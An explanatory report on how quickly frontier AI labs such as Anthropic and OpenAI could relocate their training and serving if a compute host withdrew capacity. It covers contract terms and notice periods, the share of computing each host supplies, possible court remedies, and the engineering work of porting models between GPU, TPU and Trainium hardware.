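# How Quickly a Frontier AI Lab Could Move Its Training and Serving to a New Host

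## What would a frontier lab have to move if a host cut it off?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best in the world. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. That is enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Some frontier labs belong to companies that own data centers on that scale, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent almost all the computing they use. A lab's host is the company that owns or runs the data centers where the lab trains and runs its models. Several hosts also sell AI models of their own.

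A cutoff occurs when a host withdraws some or all of a lab's computing, with or without notice. The cause could be a dispute over money or terms, a government order, or the host's decision that it needs the chips more than the lab does. The lab would then have to set up again elsewhere, and how long that takes depends heavily on which parts of its operation it can move.

### What stays behind and what travels

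Most of what a lab uses at its host's data center would stay behind. An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers, and it differs from an ordinary one mainly in how much electricity it draws in a small space. The details here come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nvidia's standard cabinet, or rack, holds 72 chips, stands a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack elsewhere. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors. Power comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as Seattle and about $32 billion of construction and equipment. A displaced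 lab therefore could not move into an ordinary empty server hall, which would lack the necessary power and cooling.

Inside the buildings, the host supplies the accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, and the interconnect, the network that joins them. A cluster is a set of many accelerators joined by a fast interconnect so that they can work together on one model. The host also supplies storage and the staff who replace failed parts and keep everything running.

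Almost everything the lab owns is information: its code, its training data and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Some of these files are small by data-center standards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a consumer hard drive. Training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from which training can restart) take up far more space, but a lab with enough time can copy them over a network.

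A lab's files are stored with its host, so a lab that loses access overnight and has no copies elsewhere has a much worse problem than a shortage of chips. Anthropic would probably not lose its released models this way. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026), so copies of the weights must already be stored with more than one host. Its half-trained models and research data may well be stored with only one.

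Code is harder to move than weights because engineers tune much of it to one kind of chip. A lab can shorten the move by doing part of it in advance. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock offering, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip across its several hosts. Anthropic built the software partly to cut costs, but it would also let the company start shifting work on the day a host withdrew.

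### Training, experiments and serving

A lab uses its computing for large training runs, research experiments, and serving (running a finished model to answer users' requests). These would recover from a cutoff at different speeds.

A large training run occupies a whole cluster for weeks or months. Its accelerators exchange results constantly, so the lab cannot split the run across small groups of chips at several hosts. Checkpoints would preserve most of the work already done, but the lab could not resume the run until it had another big cluster. Some clusters span several sites. Project Rainier, which Amazon and Anthropic work on together, has hundreds of thousands of chips in multiple American data centers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*. Such sites still need fast links between them, which cannot be set up in a week.

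Research consists of many smaller jobs, such as trial runs at various scales, tests of new ideas, and the generation of artificial training data. A lab can spread them over several hosts and drop the least promising ones when chips run short.

Serving is the easiest work to split up, because one copy of a model needs only a small group of accelerators and a lab can put the copies almost anywhere. According to Epoch AI, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and about four times that to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Users would therefore not notice if the lab moved serving to another continent, but they would notice a loss of capacity at once. Such a loss would also threaten the lab's income, which comes from serving. Forlini reported that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent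 $5.6 billion on computing.

The final training runs behind released models use a small share of a lab's computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving in 2025. If the 2024 proportion still held, final runs took roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's computing that year.

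That twentieth is a share of dollars. Experiments leave more chips idle than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic was higher. The twentieth is also an average over the year, so a single run that did all of that computing in three months would have occupied about a fifth of the fleet during that time. Even so, a lab that lost half its computing could in principle keep its most important run going by taking chips from other work. In practice, that would depend on where the run was. If it was on the cluster that the host withdrew, the lab would have to clear another cluster of comparable size, which might have a different kind of chip.

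### Whose chips, and whose buildings

The three main kinds of accelerator are GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia and AMD make GPUs, which many hosts rent out, including Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU rental specialist CoreWeave. TPUs account for about three quarters of Google's computing (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*). For years customers could get them only by renting them through Google Cloud, but Google has begun selling them as hardware while keeping most for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its own cloud in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*). Amazon rents out Trainium through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. It has also decided to start selling its chips (Chen, 2026, *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*), though it still buys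 Nvidia's in large numbers.

Many hosts offer GPUs, so a lab cut off by one can look for the same chips at another. TPUs and Trainium are harder to replace because, for now, few hosts other than Google and Amazon offer them in quantity. Software tuned to one kind of accelerator also runs slowly or not at all on another.

The five labs with the most computing differ in how exposed they are to being cut off by a host. The estimates below are Epoch AI's for December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 GPU, the industry's yardstick. All five labs probably have a good deal more computing now.

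| Lab | Who owns most of its computers | Estimated computing, in H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside hosts | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | Outside hosts | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent, Meta | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) |
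| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Its parent, SpaceX | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) |

No outside host can cut off Google DeepMind, Meta's lab or SpaceXAI, but each depends on its parent to allocate it chips. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parents divide their chips among the lab, cloud customers and other products. SpaceX now trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

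Anthropic's main hosts are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three compete with it, have invested in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs." It is trying to reduce this risk through a program named Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power, run the data centers and lease the computing to Anthropic. Forlini describes this as Anthropic standing up its own data centers, which slightly overstates its independence, because the partners would still be hosts and could cut it off. However, they would have no competing model to favor.

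By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. A lab cut off by one of them would probably end up asking another to host it.

### How severe a cutoff is

Cutoffs differ in how much computing the host withdraws, how much notice it gives, and how many hosts withdraw at once.

A lab might have to move anywhere from a few percent to nearly all of its computing. Because labs plan around growth, a host can also do serious damage by withholding new capacity while leaving existing machines running. OpenAI grew from about 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, so if its hosts had frozen it at its old size, it would have had less than a third of the power it ended up with. Delivering new capacity late is a milder form of the same thing, and the lab may struggle to prove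 that the delay was deliberate.

With notice, a lab can plan its move rather than make it in an emergency. For example, either side can end the agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, though neither can give that notice before early 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In three months a lab can copy its files, sign with another host and begin to adapt its code. If a host blocked the lab's accounts without notice, lawfully or not, the lab would have none of that time.

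The number of hosts matters because a lab with four hosts that loses one can fit its most urgent work onto the other three that same week. If a government order or a shared commercial interest led several hosts to cut the lab off at once, it would lose computing capacity and places to move its work at the same time. This is much less likely than a dispute with one company, but it would be much harder to survive.

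### Why a few weeks might matter

In ordinary business, a delay of a few weeks costs a lab money, but the harm is temporary. Some customers leave, the next model comes out late, and a rival gains business for a quarter. AI researchers worry about a different situation called takeoff, a period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. A lab's takeoff lead is how many months ahead of the next lab it is during that period.

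If one lab is three months ahead of another and a cutoff stops its research for six weeks, it loses half its lead, whether or not a takeoff is under way. But if AI has made research ten times faster, those six weeks bring as much progress as fifteen months did before. In that time, the rival could go from clearly behind to nearly level on abilities that took the whole field more than a year to develop at the old pace.

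If a lab loses its computers today, its researchers can still think, write code and plan. During takeoff, once AI systems do most of the research, a cutoff would also take away much of the lab's research workforce, because those systems run on the same accelerators as everything else.

Labs plan for such a period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop," meaning AI that improves AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. That claim is a pitch to investors, and nobody knows how large the speed-up would be. If AI made research only 1.5 times as fast, a lab cut off for six weeks would lose about nine weeks of progress at the old pace, which a well-funded lab could probably make up.

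### What sets the recovery time

Recovery time then depends on four things. The first is notice, the time between the warning and the loss. The second is porting, the work of changing the lab's software so that it runs correctly and fast on a different kind of chip. Little porting is needed if the new host has the same kind of chip. The third is spare capacity, the accelerators that another host could soon give the lab, whether idle or taken from other uses. The fourth is bringing the new cluster into use, which means installing or reassigning the machines, testing them, and finding the faults that appear only when many thousands of chips work together.

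These steps can partly overlap. Engineers can port code on a few test chips while the lab looks for a large cluster, but the lab has to find a cluster before it can get one working. So the gap is roughly the porting time or the time to find a cluster and get it working, whichever is longer, minus the notice. For illustration, suppose porting takes ten weeks, finding a cluster takes four, and getting it working takes eight. Without notice, the gap is twelve weeks, which 90 days' notice would just about cover. Halving the porting time would not shorten the gap in this example, because the lab would still be waiting for its cluster.

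## How much of a lab's computing can one host withdraw, and with how much notice?

Anthropic is most exposed to SpaceX, which probably supplies between a third and a half of Anthropic's computing and can withdraw on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have contracts with Anthropic that run for seven to ten years, but the published terms mostly concern when Anthropic may stop paying. OpenAI has at least three very large hosts, and outsiders know little about when any of them could withdraw.

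### What Anthropic has signed

The main evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock offering, filed on October 26, 2026. Mowshowitz put the computing commitments in the first version at roughly $800 billion. In the November 10 amendment, the total was $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

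The largest commitments appear below. The figures for the three big clouds come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, which took them from the November 2 amendment. The SpaceX terms and the later TPU order come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and the lease total comes from Forlini.

| Supplier | Size of commitment | Period | What could end or change it early |
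|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic may leave if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic may leave if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above; Anthropic may also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
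| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side may give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |
| Broadcom and other lessors (Anthropic Direct) | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases | Unclear |
| Google and others (more TPUs) | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions |

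Anthropic owes the three cloud providers their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

Google matters more to Anthropic than its row as a cloud host suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted roughly $400 billion of the commitments in the first filing as tied to TPUs, about half the total. Many of those chips will be in buildings that Google does not run. Epoch AI traced financing for leases on more than 1 GW of TPU systems and for five data centers from the developer Fluidstack. Lenders put up roughly $35 billion to buy the TPU systems. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, agreed to support much of that debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders rely on Anthropic's rent, so they have little reason to end its leases while it pays. Google could not simply switch these machines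 off as a landlord could, though Anthropic would still need Google for later generations of the chip.

Other capacity may never arrive. In July, AMD and Anthropic announced a deal for up to 2 GW of AMD's chips, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027, but it depends on pricing, financing and other terms (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). Anthropic would also lose $34.9 billion of computing from Lambda, a smaller cloud company, if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on a supplier finding money, buildings or permits, or on arrangements with a right to terminate, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic could therefore run short of computing because a supplier ran out of credit, even if the supplier had not chosen to cut it off.

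### How much of it is running

A host can switch off only the computing it has already delivered, so Anthropic's spending is a better guide than the huge totals to what the company could lose tomorrow. Its computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone.

About $5.0 billion of that third-quarter bill was for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two figures but did not treat them as the same money. They very probably are, at least mostly, because SpaceX's is the only large contract in the table that either side can end at short notice.

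If so, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter. It supplied a smaller share of the computing because it charged more per unit. SpaceX provided about 41% of the computing if its capacity cost one and a half times as much per unit as the rest, and about 34% if it cost twice as much.

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing has probably grown since then. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering in December 2026, at a combined price of about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Cape Fear Advisors counted $5.2 billion in fixed obligations to the longer-term suppliers for the fourth quarter. On those figures, SpaceX would account for almost two thirds of the bill at full delivery, and about 54% of the computing if it charges one and a half times as much as the other suppliers for the same amount. The 54% is probably too high, since Anthropic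 can buy more than its minimum from the other suppliers. SpaceX's share should also fall during 2027 as longer-term capacity arrives. A third to a half is a reasonable estimate for now, but no host or lab has published the actual share in chips or gigawatts.

Whether a loss on that scale would reach customers depends on how much of the computing serves them. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that serving took less than a third of the first-half computing bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the $8.9 billion bill. The same article gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research, which exceeds the whole bill, so that figure must include other things. If Anthropic lost 40% of its computing and protected every paying customer,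 it would have to cut research by a little more than half, assuming all its chips were interchangeable.

### How OpenAI moved beyond one host

OpenAI at first relied almost entirely on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and four years later its cloud, Azure, became OpenAI's exclusive provider, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). If Microsoft had withdrawn then, OpenAI would have had no other large host ready to take its work.

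Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusive computing arrangement in January 2025, but OpenAI still had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In February 2026, OpenAI signed a $50 billion deal with Amazon that included plans to run its models on Amazon's cloud, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Can Now Serve AWS and Google Cloud* (2026).

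OpenAI's current terms with Microsoft date from April 27, 2026. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) explains that Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and gets its products first, but that OpenAI may now serve all of them on any cloud. The duty to put products on Azure first lapses, at least for the products affected, if Microsoft is unable or unwilling to supply what they need. Microsoft also keeps a license to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. None of these public terms shows when Microsoft could stop supplying computing.

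OpenAI has kept adding suppliers. In October 2026 it said it planned to buy Google's TPUs, and in November it took 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years from TensorWave, a smaller host (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including some sums that are spending limits rather than commitments. Oracle has $300 billion of that (41%) and Microsoft $250 billion (34%). AIStockWire is a small outlet that tracks such deals, but its figures are consistent with those of Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein. He put OpenAI's deal with Amazon at $138 billion and its deal with CoreWeave at no more than $22.4 billion, according to 杨 (2026), *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The three largest deals generally last five to eight years.

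These shares describe future spending. Moerdler pointed out that hosts deliver capacity in batches and that construction delays could reduce or postpone the payments. Given its head start, Microsoft probably still runs more of OpenAI's current computing than its 34% share suggests, and Oracle probably runs less. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has not filed a prospectus and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts aren't public. If OpenAI goes public, it will probably have to disclose some of this.

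Oracle, OpenAI's largest host, accounts for about two fifths of OpenAI's contracts. That is similar to SpaceX's estimated share of Anthropic's running capacity, but losing Oracle would do less to disrupt current work. OpenAI would mostly lose capacity it had not yet received, whereas Anthropic would lose machines it uses every day.

### SpaceX's 90 days

In May 2026, SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk's AI company had built it to train its own model, Grok.

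Public accounts of the exit terms in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic have changed several times. SpaceX's first public prospectus, in May, described payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and a right for either party to leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). A week later, Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term: "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back." He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp," according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, described an initial period of three months before either party could give notice.

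When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, asked SpaceX why it had not filed its agreements with Anthropic, SpaceX replied in a June 1 letter that its business did not depend on them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to its own models. SpaceX had a legal reason to play down its dependence, since a company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

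Anthropic's October prospectus supersedes these accounts. The rate had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the initial periods now end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that if SpaceX gave notice at the first chance, one agreement could end by early April and the other by the end of May. In early December 2026 Anthropic therefore had about four months of protection on one agreement and nearly six on the other. Once both initial periods are over, it will never be certain of keeping any of this capacity for more than 90 days. Anthropic has published only the combined price, so outsiders cannot tell how much capacity it would lose in April and how much in May.

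The replacements might not be ready in time. Almost all of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments falls due after September 2027, well after SpaceX could leave. The longer-term contracts are firmer, and Cape Fear Advisors expects about $45.8 billion of spending on them in the year to September 2027. The firm also thinks Anthropic is itself likely to drop SpaceX first when cheaper capacity arrives. The exposure is greatest in the first half of 2027 and should then shrink if the other hosts deliver on schedule.

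Anthropic's terms were not unusually harsh. Google rents about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, and either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Reflection AI, a smaller lab, accepted the same notice period in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026).

In May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX also reserves the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and he mentioned no notice period. The companies left this right out of their press release, and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether it was in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called the clause a new supply risk for Anthropic. The termination terms that Cape Fear Advisors quoted from the October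 prospectus mention only the notice periods. If the contract does include this right, Anthropic could get much less than 90 days' notice.

### Does "non-cancelable" bind the host?

Anthropic cannot cancel its contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft unless the host seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. The term "non-cancelable" describes Anthropic's duty to pay, and the published descriptions of the three contracts do not show whether the hosts accepted an equally strict duty to deliver or kept a right to withdraw.

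If Amazon shut off capacity it had promised, that would presumably be a serious breach. If Amazon did not restore service, Anthropic could end the contract and stop owing the rest of the $110 billion. Anthropic would then avoid paying for two hosts at once, but it would still need to find replacement computers.

The minimums give hosts a reason to keep delivering, because hosts earn the money only as they hand over capacity. Sean calculates that, spread evenly, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. A host that withdrew would give up that income, though in a shortage it might sell the same capacity to someone else for more.

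Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, so they could withhold money as well as computing. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and may defer funding tied to revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion comes in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so a dispute over capacity could also delay the money. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest to cover chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Losing this funding would hurt Anthropic less than losing computing, because at the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay another host if it could find one.

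### The standard cloud terms

Most cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accept the AWS Customer Agreement, the Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service or the Microsoft Customer Agreement without negotiating. These agreements give the host much more freedom than a lab would want. The terms below are from the versions in force in 2025.

| Host | Ending the agreement without a reason | Suspending service |
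|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least 30 days' notice | At once on notice, if the customer breaches the agreement or its use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability |
| Google | 30 days' notice | After 24 hours, if the customer does not correct a breach of the usage policy; at once to protect the service or obey the law |
| Microsoft | 60 days' notice, though subscriptions already bought run to the end of their term | During a serious breach, with notice where reasonable |

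Amazon's wording is the loosest, because Amazon judges whether a customer's use could create liability. Microsoft gives the longest warning. Google gives a customer one day to correct most policy violations, which would do little to help a lab with a large training run under way.

A contract worth tens of billions of dollars almost certainly replaces the terms in the first column, because no sensible buyer would promise to spend $110 billion with a host that could leave after 30 days. The second column is more likely to survive in some form, because every host wants to be able to stop an attack or obey a court order within hours. The government can also cause sudden cutoffs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists its dispute with the Pentagon among its risks.

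How much notice Amazon, Google or Microsoft must give depends on the wording of their private contracts with the lab. It could be years if the host can end the contract only after a serious breach by the lab, or a single day if a broad suspension clause is still in the contract. The contract might also require the host to help with the move or keep the lab's files available temporarily, which would matter a great deal to a lab whose partly trained models are stored in one place.

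### What a court could order, and how fast

A lab that thought a cutoff was unlawful could sue. But American courts normally award money for a broken contract, and a trial can take a year or more, by which time the lab would have moved or collapsed. The lab would therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, an order requiring the host to keep the machines running until trial. A judge would consider whether the lab was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, which side an order would hurt more, and the public interest.

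The lab would have a good argument on harm. Chips are scarce, and the loss from a few months' delay in AI research may be impossible to price. SpaceX's own letter to the SEC refers to a shortage of frontier computing, which weakens any host's argument that a lab could easily rent elsewhere. Amazon's and Google's standard terms also exclude lost profits and generally cap damages at about a year's fees. If the lab's contract had the same cap, the lab would recover only a fraction of its losses from a long stall.

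However, judges dislike ordering companies to perform complicated services that the court would have to supervise for months. A host would also argue that it had used a right in the contract. SpaceX would probably win that argument if it had given proper notice, because the court would have no broken promise to enforce.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days. In federal court, an order made without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same length of time. A ruling on a preliminary injunction usually takes weeks. If the contract requires private arbitration, the lab can often still ask a court for an emergency order while it waits for the arbitrators.

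In the best-known case of a cloud host dropping a customer, Amazon told the social network Parler on January 9, 2021 that it would suspend the company's account the next day over violent posts. Parler sued on January 11, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix the problem. On January 21 a federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore service, because the agreement allowed Amazon to act immediately against a customer in breach. Parler was back online with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after it went offline. A frontier lab would have the money and lawyers to negotiate changes to the standard terms Parler accepted, but it would be harder to move, because Parler needed only ordinary servers.

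## Why is it hard to run a model on a different kind of chip?

A lab that kept copies of its models could still struggle to run them at a new host, because engineers write the software between the model and the chip around one chip's arithmetic units, memory and wiring. Any modern accelerator can multiply the model's weights, but the software may need to be rewritten to do it quickly. A model running at a third of the achievable speed needs three times as many chips, and after a cutoff the lab is already short of them.

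A lab that finds the same kind of chip elsewhere avoids most of this, as Anthropic probably would if it moved work from Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX to Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft.

### The layers beneath the model code

Researchers write a model in a framework, a library of ready-made mathematical operations. Most use PyTorch, which Meta developed, while Google built JAX to suit its own chips. Code at this level, such as instructions to multiply two matrices, add a third and pass the result on, looks much the same for every chip.

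A compiler then turns the model code into instructions for a particular chip. TPUs use a compiler called XLA, Trainium uses one from Amazon's Neuron tools, and Nvidia GPUs use CUDA, a large toolkit of compilers and tuned routines. The TPU and Trainium compilers generally prepare a program for inputs of one exact size. If the size changes, they must compile again, which can take minutes, so engineers pad short inputs with blanks up to a few standard lengths. Amazon's newest PyTorch software for Trainium still has this limit when it compiles a model, according to a Korean PyTorch forum post, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026). GPU code often lets input sizes vary freely, so a lab that moved it unchanged could lose a lot of time to recompiling.

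The compiler uses kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation of a model on one kind of chip. Engineers write the fastest ones by hand, in CUDA or Triton for GPUs, Pallas for TPUs and the Neuron Kernel Interface for Trainium. They have to rewrite a kernel for a new chip because its speed comes from fitting the hardware closely.

A model can run inefficiently on a new chip because its matrices don't fit the hardware well. Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. If a matrix is narrower than the grid, the compiler fills the gap with zeros, which wastes those cells. Attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones, splits its work among heads, each of a fixed width. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) calculates that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with heads 128 wide,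 can use at most half of the grid for attention. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has heads 64 wide, which limits it to a quarter unless engineers write special kernels to pack the data more tightly. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller tiles, so narrow heads waste almost no capacity there. Head width is fixed when a model is trained, so a lab can't simply change it when it moves.

Work on these lower layers makes a large difference to speed. Between April and June 2026, Google's engineers tuned Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 397 billion weights, to run on Ironwood. Google reported that, with the chip and the model unchanged, they made it about 3.1 times as fast on work that is mostly writing answers and about 4.7 times as fast on work that is mostly reading long prompts. Google's new PyTorch software was later tuned for the same model, which took hundreds of engineering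 hours, according to Ibarra and colleagues. A lab that moved in a hurry, with no kernels ready for the new chip, would start with something closer to the slower April version.

The lowest-level routines pass data between chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part and they exchange results many times for every word the model writes. In one common exchange, every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. The best way to do this depends on which chips have direct links to each other.

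### How the wiring shapes the software

The three main systems differ in how many chips share the fast network and how those chips are linked. Ibarra and colleagues describe the TPU pod, AWS and SemiAnalysis describe Amazon's 64-chip server for Trainium2, and Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's rack. The memory totals for Ironwood and Nvidia use Google's figures for memory per chip.

| System | Chips on the fast network | How the links run | Memory |
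|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood TPU pod | Blocks of 64, joined into pods of up to 9,216 | A three-dimensional grid; each chip links to six neighbors | About 12.3 terabytes per block |
| Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | A grid of the same kind, four chips long in each direction | About 6.6 terabytes |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | Switches connect every GPU to every other | About 20.7 terabytes |

In both grids, extra links join the two ends of each row to make a ring, so data can take the shorter way around. Data for a distant chip still has to pass through other chips, whereas in Nvidia's rack it crosses one switch.

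Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 4 trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 4 terabytes in all. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. In this example, each layer has 512 experts and uses 10 for each token, as Qwen3.5 does.

On the Nvidia rack, 512 experts do not divide evenly among 72 GPUs. The simplest plan gives eight experts to each of 64 GPUs and leaves the other eight GPUs for other work. Each of the 64 holds about 63 gigabytes of weights and has about 225 gigabytes free for the working data stored for each user's conversation.

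On the Trainium2 UltraServer, the experts divide evenly, again with eight on each chip. But each chip has about 103 gigabytes of memory, which leaves around 40 for conversations. The lab would have to serve far fewer users at once, spread the model over two servers, or store the model's numbers in fewer bits.

The exchange of tokens also changes. When a chip finishes its share of the attention work, it has to send each token to the chips that hold the chosen experts. In the Nvidia rack, it can send them directly. In the UltraServer's grid, a message between two chips crosses about three links on average and six at most. If every chip sends the same amount to every other, the grid's links carry about three times as much traffic, so with equal bandwidth per chip the exchange would take about three times as long.

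An engineer would therefore not copy the Nvidia routine. On a grid, chips often do better to pass partial sums around each ring, combining numbers as they go so that less data travels. However, Ibarra and colleagues found that in many cases a TPU grid delivers small messages of this kind sooner than Nvidia's switches do.

Google made similar choices when it put Qwen3.5 on eight TPU devices (each Ironwood chip counts as two). Part of the model's attention has only two heads of one type, too few to split across eight devices. Copying them to every device used so much memory that the system could handle only about 200 requests at once instead of the planned 512. Google changed the split so that each device did all the attention work for its own group of requests, while the 512 experts stayed spread out, 64 to a device. It then wrote a new routine to add up the experts' results, first between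 the two halves of each chip and then between chips.

A lab has to redo some of this work even if it stays with one supplier. Amazon's Trainium3 servers replace the grid with switches that connect all the chips to each other, according to AWS. This brings Amazon's design closer to Nvidia's, so moving between the two should get easier as the new servers replace the old. Google's newest chip for serving, TPU 8i, also drops the grid, while its training chip, TPU 8t, keeps it.

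Training uses many more chips than one rack or server holds, so it depends even more on the wiring between them. Nvidia's fast links stop at the edge of the rack, so engineers write GPU software to keep the heaviest exchanges inside it where possible. In a TPU pod, the fast network reaches thousands of chips, so engineers can split each layer across many more of them.

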